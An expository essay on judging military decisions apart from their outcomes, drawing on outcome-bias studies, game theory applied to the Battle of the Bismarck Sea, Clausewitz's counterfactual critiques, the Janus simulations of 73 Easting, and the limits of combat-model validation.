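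Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On the same scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was wider than in the original study, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer. But most participants thought that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said it should not, and they also rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Neither study included a group that heard no outcome, so it is unclear how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it.

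Training and rank don't seem to stop people from judging a decision by its outcome. In *Either a medal or a corporal* (Lipshitz), officers of the Israel Defense Forces evaluated four versions of one military decision, in which the decision-maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for, and either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified. *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions* (Lipshitz and Barak), a further study of Israeli officers, found that bad outcomes affected the evaluations more than good ones did. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports the same bias in experienced pilots judging decisions in simulated flights.

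A military reviewer faces a second distortion, hindsight bias, because people who know what happened tend to overestimate how likely it was. Baron and Hershey removed this bias by stating the probabilities, but nobody can state them after a real battle. A reviewer who knows that the reserve battalion was in the north will probably think that the staff should have given the north more than a 20 percent chance, and will then think less of the decision even at the odds the staff had.

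### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, avoid the problem by defining a good decision separately from its outcome. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, named the field.

Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* quotes Howard's definition of a good outcome as one that we wish would happen. A good decision is a logical one, given the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences. In a 1984 passage that Baron and Hershey quote, the psychologist Ward Edwards treated a decision as a bet whose quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains that poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". A player who backs a hand with a 51 percent chance of winning has chosen correctly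 but will still lose 49 percent of the time.

The distinction is sound, but it is easier to apply in poker than in war. A poker player can calculate the 51 percent from the cards, but Napoleon could not calculate the chance that Alexander would make peace. For Howard, a probability describes what someone knows, not how often something happens. On that view, if Napoleon was sincerely confident that Alexander would yield, marching on Moscow was logical, and the remaining question is whether his confidence was justified.

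Howard's fuller test lists six elements of a high-quality decision: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, reliable information, clear preferences, correct logic and a commitment to act. The National Academies similarly want a decision-maker's beliefs to match the facts. A reviewer could apply such a list to an operation plan before the operation begins, asking whether the staff considered a second crossing site and where it got its figure of 80 percent. This avoids blaming the staff for bad luck, but the reviewer must still judge whether the information was reliable enough.

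The reasoning behind a military plan is easier to review than the reasoning behind most decisions, because a staff writes down its assumptions and estimates before it acts. If the staff dates and keeps those records, a reviewer can read what the planners thought at the time instead of reconstructing it after a defeat. By contrast, Training magazine declines to say whether Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was a good decision, because outsiders know too little about how he made it.

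### When results are good evidence

Someone may object that results are the only honest test of a plan, because wars are fought to be won and planners can always blame bad luck if nobody may judge them by results. Another speaker in the Stanford GSB conversation makes this complaint about employees, saying "I can't teach you" if a person attributes every failure to a bad outcome and never to a bad decision.

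The objection is right about some results. A result's strength as evidence depends on how much more often a good plan produces it than a mediocre one does. Each case in the table starts from even odds that the plan is good.

| Good plans succeed | Mediocre plans succeed | Chance the plan was good, after one success | After one failure | Trials of each kind needed to tell the rates apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
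| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% | about 390 |
| 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% | about 93 |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% | about 20 |
| 99% | 97% | 51% | 25% | about 770 |

In the third row, a failure is much more informative than a success because good plans hardly ever fail. If a staff calls its plan nearly certain to work and it fails at once, the reviewer has good reason to doubt either the plan or the staff's estimate. This may partly excuse the Israeli officers who gave more weight to bad outcomes. The last row is an attack on a hopelessly weak enemy, where even a lopsided victory shows almost nothing about the plan because almost any plan would succeed.

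A lopsided victory over an equal enemy can be strong evidence of a good plan. Suppose one good plan in ten makes such an enemy surrender within a day, but only one mediocre plan in a hundred does. If a reviewer initially thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or mediocre, one such surrender raises the probability that it is good to about 91 percent. The reviewer needs some reason to believe those two rates, but does not need to know them exactly. If the rate for mediocre plans were one in fifty, the probability would still be about 83 percent.

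Repetition helps when the trials are alike. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* says that consistently better decisions lead to consistently better outcomes on average. An army can see such averages in work it does thousands of times, such as scheduling convoys, but not in an invasion, which it plans once.

Results also deserve more weight when the reviewer knows little else. Baron and Hershey write that when a reviewer knows only the outcome, it is reasonable to start by supposing that a disaster, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from a bad decision. That is a reason to open an inquiry, but once the inquiry has found out what the decision-makers knew, the outcome adds little evidence about the quality of their decision.

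Investigators can also learn more from one operation than whether it succeeded. Clausewitz writes that if the enemy surprises an army and it can't deploy, nobody need doubt the effect of the surprise, because cause and effect are close together. The connection is much less direct when an army divides its attack and loses. According to theory, dividing an attack lowers the chance of success, but Clausewitz would not let a critic blame the defeat on the division without tracing how one led to the other, or treat a victory as proof that the theory is wrong. Even a critic who has traced the connection must name a better alternative before finding fault.

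Armies are more likely to do this tracing after a defeat. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, compared two groups of soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. After each day's training, one group reviewed only its failures, while the other also reviewed its successes and improved significantly more. The invented brigade left the traffic schedule out of its plan before anyone knew where the enemy's reserve was. If the brigade had got across the river, only a review of successes would have caught that mistake.

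## Can a plan be good regardless of what the enemy does?

The invented brigade's staff gave the enemy's reserve battalion an 80 percent chance of being in the south, as if its position did not depend on the brigade's plan. But the enemy commander decides where the battalion goes, and he will try to put it wherever the brigade plans to cross. The northern crossing has a 70 percent chance of success if the battalion is in the south and a 20 percent chance if it is in the north, and the staff cannot combine these into a single figure without guessing what he will choose.

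Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, lays plans out in a table. Each plan is a row, each enemy reply is a column, and each cell holds a result, or payoff. If one plan does at least as well as another in every column and better in at least one, it *dominates* the other, and a commander can prefer it without knowing how the enemy thinks. Neither of the brigade's crossings dominates, because each is better in one column. The commander therefore needs a rule for comparing whole rows, and the choice of plan can depend on the rule.

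### The Battle of the Bismarck Sea

Haywood's *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) analysed two decisions from the Second World War as games. The better known dates from early 1943, when a Japanese convoy had to carry troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could sail along the island's north or south coast. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces, could concentrate his search on only one side.

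The payoffs are days of bombing, and *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) gives the facts needed to work them out. The voyage took three days by either route. In the north, cloud would hide the convoy for the first day. If the aircraft were on the wrong side, moving them would use up another day.

| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search north | 3 − 1 = 2 days | 3 − 1 = 2 days | 2 days |
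| Search south | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 day | 3 days | 1 day |

Kenney's decision to search north was sound because it promised two days of bombing whichever way the convoy went, while searching south might have yielded only one. Searching south would have been better if the convoy had gone south, yielding three days. In that case a critic could have said correctly that Kenney lost a day of bombing, but would have been wrong to fault his decision.

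Bainbridge reaches the same answer by different reasoning. He adds up the days in each American row, gets four both times, and concludes that the Americans have no reason to prefer either side until they consider what the Japanese will do. But adding up a row treats the two routes as equally likely. A commander who compares the worst cases can choose the north straight away.

The Japanese wanted as few days of bombing as possible. The northern route meant two days if Kenney searched north and one if he searched south, while the southern route meant two or three. The northern route therefore dominated, meaning it was at least as good as the alternative whatever the enemy did, and no other plan in the table had this property. The Japanese took it, and Allied aircraft and torpedo boats sank every transport and half the escorting destroyers. Only some 1,200 of about 6,900 troops reached Lae.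 A dominant plan is better than the other plans in the table, but all of them may be bad. Later that month another Japanese convoy landed its troops without loss at Hansa Bay, much farther west.

When both sides choose the north, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this outcome a saddle point. Kenney could even have announced his choice in advance, because no Japanese reply would have reduced the bombing to less than two days.

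Kenney may not really have faced this game. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, writes that facts revealed long after Haywood's article "bear upon the core of that paper". Intercepted radio messages had given the Americans the convoy's starting point, destination and date, though not its route, according to Bainbridge. If they had known the route as well, the table would have had a single column. The arithmetic would still be correct, but Kenney's choice would not be an example of planning against an enemy who might do either of two things.

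### Capabilities and intentions

US doctrine at the time directed a commander to choose the most promising course of action given the enemy's *capabilities*, meaning everything the enemy could do to oppose it. The alternative is to plan against the enemy's *intentions*, meaning what the commander thinks the enemy will do. Haywood called the doctrine conservative and used game theory to work out the risk of departing from it.

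In the Bismarck Sea the risk is easy to calculate. If *s* is the chance that the convoy sails south, searching south gives an average of 1 × (1 − *s*) + 3 × *s* = 1 + 2*s* days of bombing. That beats the two days from searching north only if *s* is above 50 percent. In January a Japanese convoy to Lae had followed the south coast. A commander who expected the enemy to repeat himself might have put *s* well above half, searched south and got only one day of bombing because the convoy sailed north.

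The two approaches also lead to different choices for the invented brigade. Its commander planned on intentions when he crossed in the north. If he had planned on capabilities, he would have compared the worst cases, 20 percent in the north and 40 percent in the south, and crossed in the south. Napoleon also planned on intentions when he marched on Moscow, since Alexander was always capable of refusing to make peace.

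Cantwell's US Army monograph *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (2003) defends planning for what an enemy can do rather than for what he seems to intend. Whatever he intends must be among the things he can do, so a plan that allows for all of them also allows for his intentions. Cantwell cites Haywood's example of Pearl Harbor, where American strategy took no account of Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. He concedes that the main drawback is a shortage of forces, since a commander seldom has enough to cover everything the enemy can do and still concentrate against him. In December 1941, for example, Japan could have attacked many places besides Hawaii.

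Cantwell's other example comes from a classroom replay of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The player commanding the Arab side planned against Israel's air force and its system for calling up reservists, and kept his troops under anti-aircraft cover until the Israeli air force was gone. He achieved all his operational objectives in the first turn. Cantwell argues that the plan would also have worked against tougher Israeli defences, but the replay tested it against only one defence, which favoured the plan.

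### A game with no single best plan

Comparing worst cases was enough for Kenney to choose a plan because his table had a saddle point, but many tables have none. Suppose a force can attack along a road (attack A) or over a ridge (attack B), and the defender has enough anti-tank guns to cover only one of them. The percentages are the attacker's chances of success.

| | Guns cover the ridge | Guns cover the road | Worst case |
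|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, by the road | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Attack B, over the ridge | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| A with probability 0.375, otherwise B | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A commander who follows the worst-case rule and must pick a single plan will choose B, which guarantees 40 percent. But a defender who expects B will cover the ridge, which makes A the better attack. If the defender expects A, he will cover the road, and B becomes the better attack again. Neither side can settle on a choice as long as either can predict the other.

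The attacker can get out of the circle by leaving the choice to chance, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability of choosing A. The attacker wants the same chance of success against both defences, because otherwise the defender would pick whichever was worse for him:

0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.375, which the attacker can produce by drawing a slip from a helmet that holds three marked A and five marked B. The chance of success is then 55 percent whichever way the guns point, 15 percentage points more than any single plan can guarantee. This holds even if the defender knows how many slips of each kind are in the helmet, as long as he doesn't see which one is drawn.

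The defender's best policy is to cover each approach half the time. Attack A then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, and attack B with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7. Both come to 55 percent, so the attacker could choose A every time and do just as well, until the defender noticed and moved all his guns to the road.

This makes the plan hard to grade. Suppose two staffs submit identical plans for attack A, but one drew it from the helmet and the other always attacks by road. A grader who sees only the document has to give both the same mark, yet against an opponent who has studied them, the first staff can expect to succeed 55 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The grader also cannot fault either staff for preferring A to B, because neither attack is better against the defender's best mix. The first staff's work was better because of the policy that produced the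 plan, which the document does not show. Even with a long record of results, the grader could not tell the two staffs apart while the defender kept to his half-and-half mix, since both would win 55 percent of their battles.

Haywood thought mixed strategies were harder to use than the rest of the theory but might help, particularly in small military organisations. A platoon that sends out a patrol every night can choose its route at random so that the enemy can't predict it. A general who chose a plan at random and lost an army would have trouble explaining the decision, even if choosing at random had been the best policy available.

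### Searching for the enemy's reply

These tables have two columns each, but a real enemy has far more than two possible replies. An evaluator could have a program search for damaging ones. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this kind. It uses 150 synthetic scenarios, 30 for each of five templates, including maritime interdiction, air-defence suppression and humanitarian evacuation. The planner, BLUE, has one fixed plan per scenario. The opponent, RED, generates one or more replies at random and uses the highest-scoring one.

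When RED generated a single reply, BLUE won 135 of 150 simulated contests (90 percent). When RED generated eight replies and kept the best, BLUE won 123 (82 percent) with the same plans. With eight replies, BLUE still won every maritime and humanitarian scenario, but it won only 47 percent of the scenarios in the template that mixed several kinds of forces.

Kapanova and colleagues also compute BLUE's advantage on a scale where 0.5 means the two sides' plans score equally. It fell from 0.518 with one reply to 0.486 with eight and 0.480 with sixteen, the largest number they tried. Because it was still falling at sixteen, a figure for how well a plan does against "the enemy" means little unless the evaluator also states how thoroughly the enemy searched for replies.

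The search can find stronger RED plans in general but not the particular weakness of a given BLUE plan, because the software scores each plan separately. A plan's score is 0.5 times its effectiveness, minus 0.3 times its cost, minus 0.2 times its risk, and BLUE's advantage is the rescaled difference between its score and RED's. The highest-scoring reply to one BLUE plan is therefore the highest-scoring reply to any other. BLUE's average score stays at about 0.23, and the whole fall in its advantage comes from RED picking better plans of its own. If the Bismarck Sea had worked like this, one search area would have beaten the other by the same margin whichever way the convoy sailed, and there would have been no reason to choose between them by drawing slips from a helmet.

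In another part of the test, software agents propose several BLUE plans, look at RED's strongest reply to each, and revise the best two by adding a countermeasure, such as spare supply routes if RED targets supplies. The agents selected a revised plan in 75 percent of scenarios, but the measured reduction in RED's pressure was only 0.003, which is within the margin of error.

Kapanova and colleagues write that their benchmark "provides no evidence about real-world decision quality", that its synthetic scores and simplified simulator may not match expert judgment, and that 150 scenarios built from templates cannot represent real operational planning. They tested a fixed local program instead of a live language model. They also report an error in an early version, which stored a description of how each scenario was framed but ignored it when generating plans, so a test of how much framing mattered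 gave a result of exactly zero.

### When the payoffs are guesses

Kenney's table is unusually tidy because days of bombing are easy to count. But the damage in the battle was not proportional to the time under attack, although Bainbridge says both sides knew from experience that it would be. On 2 March only heavy bombers could reach the convoy, and they sank one transport. The next day the ships came within range of lighter aircraft whose crews had practised attacking at very low altitude, and those attacks did most of the damage. Two cells marked "2 days" may therefore represent quite different numbers of sunken ships, depending on which days they are.

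Most staffs cannot measure outcomes in anything as countable as days, so they have to rank them by judgment. Cantwell does this for East Prussia in August 1914, when two Russian armies were invading and the younger Moltke sent his two corps there. Cantwell sets four German courses against six Russian ones and ranks the 24 combinations from 1, the worst for Germany, to 24, the best. After the check for dominance, the Germans can either attack in the north while holding in the south or defend along the river Vistula. The table has no saddle point, and a computer program calculates that the Germans should attack in the north with probability 7.7 percent and defend on the Vistula with probability 92.3 percent.

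Those decimals depend on treating the ranks as quantities, so that the step from 9 to 10 is as large as the step from 23 to 24. A staff that has only put outcomes in order has not established how large the steps are. Suppose it keeps the same order but decides that the outcome ranked 9, a Russian attack in the south against the Vistula line, is worth 5, and squeezes the values of the outcomes ranked 4 to 8 together to fit below it. With the other values unchanged, the Germans should now attack in the north 29 percent of the time. The worst-case choice of a single plan is still the Vistula, because it depends only on the order.

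Cantwell's ranking is also a guess. The Germans left a thin screen in the north, attacked in the south and destroyed the Russian Second Army, although he had eliminated attacking in the south as a dominated course. The victory does not prove his ranking wrong, and a defence on the Vistula might have served Germany even better, but there is no correct ranking to check his against. He also notes that his payoffs left out politics, which made a withdrawal to the Vistula extremely unwelcome in Germany. Payoffs can come from a simulation instead of a staff's judgment, but they are then only as good as the simulation's model of combat.

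Guessing what a result is worth to the enemy is harder still. Haywood's kind of game treats one side's gain as the other's loss, an assumption that Cantwell thinks holds better in small engagements than in whole wars. Cantwell recounts that after the Gulf War of 1991, the allies said they had achieved all their objectives, while Saddam Hussein's government counted its own survival as a victory. An enemy who values results differently may choose a course of action that looks foolish in the planner's table. Planners also fill in cells by assuming that the enemy resembles them. In the Second World War, Allied air planners left the German electricity grid alone because they believed it had plenty of spare capacity, as the American system did, when it actually had far less.

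### Replies missing from the table

A plan's worst case covers only the enemy replies that the planner thought to list. Suppose the defender in the road-and-ridge example has a third option that the attacker overlooked, which is to keep his guns mobile behind the front. Attack A then succeeds 40 percent of the time and attack B 30 percent. The attacker's mix of the two, which seemed to guarantee a 55 percent chance of success, now guarantees only about 34 percent. The best mix is now to use attack A, by road, four times in five, which guarantees 38 percent.

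Planning on capabilities does not remove this problem, because a staff can only allow for the capabilities it has thought of. A longer list of enemy options helps. Before the Bismarck Sea battle, the Allied bomber command prepared three plans, one for a convoy bound for Lae, one for a convoy that split in two, and one for a convoy bound for Madang, farther up the coast. The famous table has no column for the last two cases. A program that searches for replies is limited in the same way as a staff, because it can only combine the kinds of action its designers gave it.

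The Japanese captains faced such a move on the morning of 3 March. Australian Beaufighters, armed with cannon and machine guns, came in low as if to drop torpedoes. The ships turned to face them, the standard defence because it gives a torpedo a narrower target. Turning also let the Beaufighters fire along the length of each ship, at the bridge and the anti-aircraft guns, just before the low-level bombers arrived.

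## Can history or simulation show what another plan would have done?

When the Japanese captains turned towards the Beaufighters, they exposed the whole length of their ships to gunfire. They might have lost fewer ships by holding their course, or the bombers behind the Beaufighters might have sunk just as many. Nobody can find out, because the attack happened only once.

### The missing half of the comparison

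Some notation makes the difficulty exact. Take two plans, A and B, and let Y be whatever result matters, such as the number of ships that survive. Y(A) is the result if the force uses plan A, and Y(B) is the result if the same force uses plan B in the same situation. The effect of choosing A over B is

effect = Y(A) − Y(B)

A force that uses plan A produces Y(A) and can no longer produce Y(B), the counterfactual, so nobody ever observes both. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Better records don't solve it, because even a film of the convoy's whole last morning would show only Y(A).

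Doctors have the same problem with every patient, since someone who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. Researchers get around this by estimating the drug's average effect across many patients instead of its effect on one. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 2,000 patients, and 1,000 get the drug and 1,000 don't. The coin toss doesn't depend on how ill anyone is, so the two groups should be much alike, and each group's results can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other. If 700 recover with the drug and 600 without it, the drug raises the recovery rate by about 10 percentage points.

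The average does not show how many patients the drug helped and how many it harmed. Among every 1,000 patients, it may have helped 100 and harmed nobody, or helped 400 and harmed 300. The trial's figures would be the same in both cases. A doctor can still use the average because many future patients will resemble the ones in the trial.

Wars are too few, too different and too closely connected to one another for a statistical comparison to show what another plan would have done. Commanders also choose plans to suit the situation rather than at random, so a comparison of plans is partly a comparison of situations. If brigades cross at the steep site only when the enemy is guarding the easy one, steep crossings will fail more often than easy ones, even if every brigade chose correctly.

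Engineers can compare two fuels by running an engine on one and then on the other, assuming that the engine hasn't changed in between. An army that has tried plan A has lost men, used up supplies and taught the enemy something, so it can't try plan B from the same starting point.

### Clausewitz at Mantua

Historians who want to compare plans have to argue about one that nobody tried. Clausewitz expected a critic to name a better alternative and then prove it was better by comparing how well each choice served the aim of the campaign. He complained that most critics stopped after naming the alternative, so that others asserted the opposite and the dispute never ended.

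His example is Napoleon's siege of Mantua, in northern Italy, in 1796. An Austrian army under Wurmser was approaching in separate columns to relieve the town. On 30 July Napoleon gave up the siege and marched out to beat the columns one at a time. He succeeded and was widely admired for it. But he had to abandon his heavy siege guns and couldn't replace them during that campaign. Mantua had been close to falling, but it held out for another six months because he could now only blockade it.

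Critics treated the delay as unavoidable because they could think of nothing better, but Clausewitz suggested that Napoleon could have stayed behind lines of circumvallation, a ring of earthworks facing outwards that protects a besieging army from a relieving one. Armies had often used such lines successfully under Louis XIV, and Clausewitz blamed fashion for nobody even proposing them a century later. He thought that 40,000 of the best infantry in the world, behind strong lines, had so little to fear from Wurmser's 50,000 that the Austrians would probably not have attacked.

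Clausewitz then allows that the earthworks might have been the riskier choice. In that case Napoleon had to choose between a more likely victory that would hardly affect whether Mantua fell and a less likely one that would decide it. To use invented numbers, if the chance of success was 90 percent in the field and 60 percent behind the earthworks, the earthworks were the better bet only if saving the siege was worth more than one and a half times as much as beating the columns. Clausewitz thinks it was worth far more, but he gives no odds and says he isn't trying to establish the point fully.

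Clausewitz works out a longer proof for February 1814, when Napoleon beat Blücher's army in France and then turned on Schwarzenberg's. He was convinced that Napoleon should have chased Blücher to the Rhine. He argued that changing direction wastes time and lets a shaken enemy recover, and that the enterprising Blücher was the opponent who drew the other allies along. He also argued that Blücher had no significant reserves before the Rhine, and that rumours of his rout would have terrified Schwarzenberg's irresolute staff.

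A reader can now challenge each reason separately, which is better than having two critics contradict each other. The last reason is a guess about how frightened some officers would have been by news that never reached them. Clausewitz expected controversy to end once a critic had traced a case back to simple truths, but he also admitted that his reasons would leave some people unconvinced, and he could not show them Y(B), the outcome under plan B.

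### Fighting the Battle of 73 Easting again

A computer simulation can go back to the start of a battle, so it seems to provide what Clausewitz lacked. The best-known attempt to replay a real battle this way is a simulation of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map of the Iraqi desert. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard and destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American Bradley fighting vehicle and killed one of its crew, and American fire destroyed a second American vehicle.

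Researchers surveyed the battlefield immediately after the battle and interviewed the participants. They then repeatedly showed the participants a computer reconstruction and corrected it. The resulting database tracked individual vehicles minute by minute.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, used the battle to ask why the Coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops in the war. He thought Iraqi mistakes had given advanced American weapons unusually good targets, and that neither alone would have kept losses so low. To test this, he simulated the battle in Janus, a US Army program that represents each vehicle separately and lets chance affect the results.

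He varied two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground, and their outposts had failed to warn the main force of the attack. He also varied two American advantages. Thermal sights let American gunners see through the sandstorm, and Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles because the Americans commanded the air. Finally, he tried a clumsier American advance, with the attackers strung out in small groups.

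| Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | Change on the American side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaped sand | None | None (the base case) | 2 |
| Heaped sand | Yes | None | about 2 |
| Dug in | None | None | 5 |
| Dug in | Yes | None | almost 50 |
| Heaped sand | None | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Heaped sand | Yes | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Heaped sand | None | No thermal sights or command of the air | 40 |
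| Heaped sand | None | Strung-out advance | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis both dug in and had warning, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. A tank dug in deeply enough stays out of sight until its own commander sees a target. In the sandstorm, commanders could see targets only at short range, so the thermal sights could not detect the dug-in tanks from far away.

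The effect of digging in depended on whether the Iraqis had warning. The table shows that digging in raised American losses by 3 vehicles if the Iraqis had no warning and by about 48 if they did. A historian could therefore be right that better positions would have made little difference in the battle as it happened, but that conclusion would be badly wrong if a single working radio had warned the Iraqis.

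### What the model had to assume

Biddle's runs started from a version of the battle that Christenson and Zirkle built in *73 Easting Battle Replication* (1992). Even with such rich data, they had to fill gaps. They didn't know which Iraqi tanks had already been destroyed by aircraft, so they treated all of them as manned and working. They left out the Iraqi counterattacks because they had no reliable data on them. They included 147 Iraqi soldiers on foot, while the Army's own version of the battle had 310. The sandstorm setting would not run on their version of the Janus software, so they chose a clear day and limited ordinary sights to 400 metres.

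Other assumptions matter more for the results in the table. Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless an analyst adds mistakes. The simulated Iraqis in the base case therefore shot better than the real ones and maintained their vehicles better. In the run where the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, the Iraqis were in effect a well-trained American force with Iraqi equipment. Biddle acknowledges this, and warns that the real Iraqis could not have achieved that result just by digging in better.

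The depth of the holes also mattered. Biddle assumed that each tank had a ramp, so it could hide completely and drive up to fire. The US Army's analysts assumed shallower positions that always left the turret showing. In their analysis, the better-prepared Iraqis did about as well as Biddle's did with only one mistake corrected, which suggests a handful of American losses instead of almost 50.

Biddle also kept both sides' movements as they had been in 1991, apart from some delayed arrivals in the strung-out advance. He reasoned that the Americans had not chosen their route because of their sights or the Iraqis' lack of warning, and H. R. McMaster, a troop commander in the battle, told him he would have used the same plan of manoeuvre anyway. That reasoning applies only to the start of the attack. A real regiment that had lost half its vehicles would probably have stopped, pulled back or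 called for help, but the simulated one kept to its historical tracks. The runs show what the original plan would have produced if nobody had changed it, but units seldom leave a plan unchanged.

The lesson also depends on which alternatives the analyst tests. Christenson and Zirkle tried to improve the Iraqi defence by turning every vehicle to face the attack. It made almost no difference, and they concluded that American sensors had largely determined the result. When they gave the Iraqis thermal sights too, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one, and turning the Iraqi vehicles then made the American defeat almost total. Biddle used the same model and battle but thought of a different improvement, and he drew a conclusion about skill. Clausewitz had said that finding the untried alternative was a creative act, and an analyst using a simulation still has to do it.

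Two critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, objected that Biddle was drawing conclusions about modern war from a computer simulation of one short battle. Biddle (1997) replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulations filled about eight of his article's forty pages, and that he had used them to test a theory he had reached by other means. He valued them because they let him change one thing at a time, whereas real battles differ in many ways at once. Another critic cited a battle in which US Marines with older tanks beat off an Iraqi attack. Biddle answered that defending is easier than attacking, so the battle was little evidence of how much the tanks' sights mattered.

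Biddle is right that the control guarantees that the change in sights caused the change in losses inside Janus. Showing that the same would hold in the desert requires evidence from outside the model, and he has some. At the Army's National Training Center in California, American units with M1A1 tanks and thermal sights regularly lost mock battles to a highly skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-type tanks. Those losses support his general claim that good sights don't guarantee an easy victory, but not the particular figure of almost 50 vehicles.

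### When more troops make the result worse

A planner may not need a simulation to predict the exact number of losses. It is enough if the simulation reliably shows which of two plans is better. The journal article *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) explains that this requires monotonicity, which means that each addition to one side's combat power must give that side a result at least as good as before.

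Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a report for the research organisation RAND, showed that combat models can be non-monotonic, meaning that strengthening a side can make its result worse. They used a simple model in which a side decides whether to send reinforcements by looking at the state of the battle, and found that such reversals could be widespread. They linked the reversals to mathematical chaos, where tiny changes at the start lead to very different endings, and showed that larger and more complex models can behave this way too.

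A much simpler, invented example shows how this can happen. A defending force loses 100 soldiers an hour. Its headquarters reviews the battle at the end of each hour. If fewer than 800 soldiers are left, it calls for the reserve, which takes three and a half hours to arrive and is strong enough to save the position. If fewer than 450 are left, it orders a retreat.

| Soldiers at the start | Headquarters calls the reserve | Soldiers at the last review before it arrives | Result |
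|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | after 2 hours | 480 | holds |
| 1,040 | after 3 hours | 440 | retreats |
| 1,080 | after 3 hours | 480 | holds |
| 1,140 | after 4 hours | 440 | retreats |

Adding 60 soldiers makes the force lose a battle it would otherwise have won. With 1,040 men, the force still looks healthy after two hours, so the headquarters waits another hour before calling for help, and the extra soldiers don't last that long. With another 40 soldiers, the force wins again.

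Reserves do arrive too late in real wars, so a reversal like this isn't necessarily a mistake in the model. But the tipping points depend on details that no planner knows, such as whether the headquarters will hold its reviews on the hour or at twenty past. If an evaluator compares a plan that starts with 980 soldiers in this position with one that starts with 1,040, the simulation ranks the plan with fewer soldiers first, but a slightly different review timetable could reverse the order.

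Real losses are never exactly 100 an hour, and letting them vary at random would turn the sudden jumps into gradual changes in the chance of holding, but this helps only if the analyst does it well. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, explored the RAND model's 18 adjustable quantities, including starting strengths, loss rates and the thresholds for reinforcing and withdrawing. He found reversals across broad regions of the possible settings, and randomness could either reduce them or make them worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, likewise found that the results could depend substantially on where the analyst added randomness and how much. In the invented battle, an analyst could vary the losses, the reserve's travel time or the hour of the review, and would have to justify the choice.

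An evaluator who reports that one plan beat another in a simulation should also report what happened when the starting strengths and timings changed a little. If these small changes keep reversing the result, the simulation doesn't show which plan is better.

### What it would take to validate a combat model

To validate a model is to show that it matches the real world closely enough for a particular use. Validating a combat model would require detailed records of many battles, including the forces, the ground, the weather and the orders. The modellers would have to predict the results of battles they had not used to adjust the model. Their predictions would have to match the course of the fighting as well as the final losses, because the model might get the losses right by accident.

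Christenson and Zirkle came closer to this than most. They had expected to adjust their base case until it fitted the history, but didn't need to because the simulated losses were already close to the real ones. However, their figures were averages of only three runs, because money ran out, and an outcome this lopsided is easy to reproduce. Any model in which the Americans see and shoot first will have them winning with few losses.

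The simulated fighting also differed from the real fighting. American tanks fired 477 rounds in the simulation and 125 in the battle. Christenson and Zirkle had no data on the depleted uranium ammunition that the real tanks carried, and their simulated rounds were probably too weak. More than a quarter of the simulated rounds were also fired at targets other than tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Christenson and Zirkle did not think the difference in rounds fired was cause for concern, and they wrote that they did not intend the exercise to "verify" Janus. But the mismatch would matter to someone using the model to judge a supply plan, who would order almost four times as much ammunition as the tanks needed.

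Comparing plans requires still more of a model. Reproducing 73 Easting tests a model only on Y(A), the battle as the two sides fought it. Y(B), the battle with Iraqi tanks dug in, never happened, so there is no record to compare the model's result with. The closest thing to a test of Y(B) would be a comparison with other battles in which defenders did dig in. On the validity of Janus, Biddle refers readers to work by Lester Ingber and colleagues, which includes a comparison of combat models with data from exercises. Exercises can supply more cases than wars, but they don't reproduce the fear of being killed.

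Forecasts made before a war are a harsher test. Biddle reports that every published forecast of Coalition casualties in the Gulf War was too high, the best by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six and most by more than ten. The forecasts came from a variety of methods, and one surprising war isn't enough to discredit them all. Biddle attributes the overestimates to the usual methods, which counted weapons and their technical performance but neglected the skill of the people using them.

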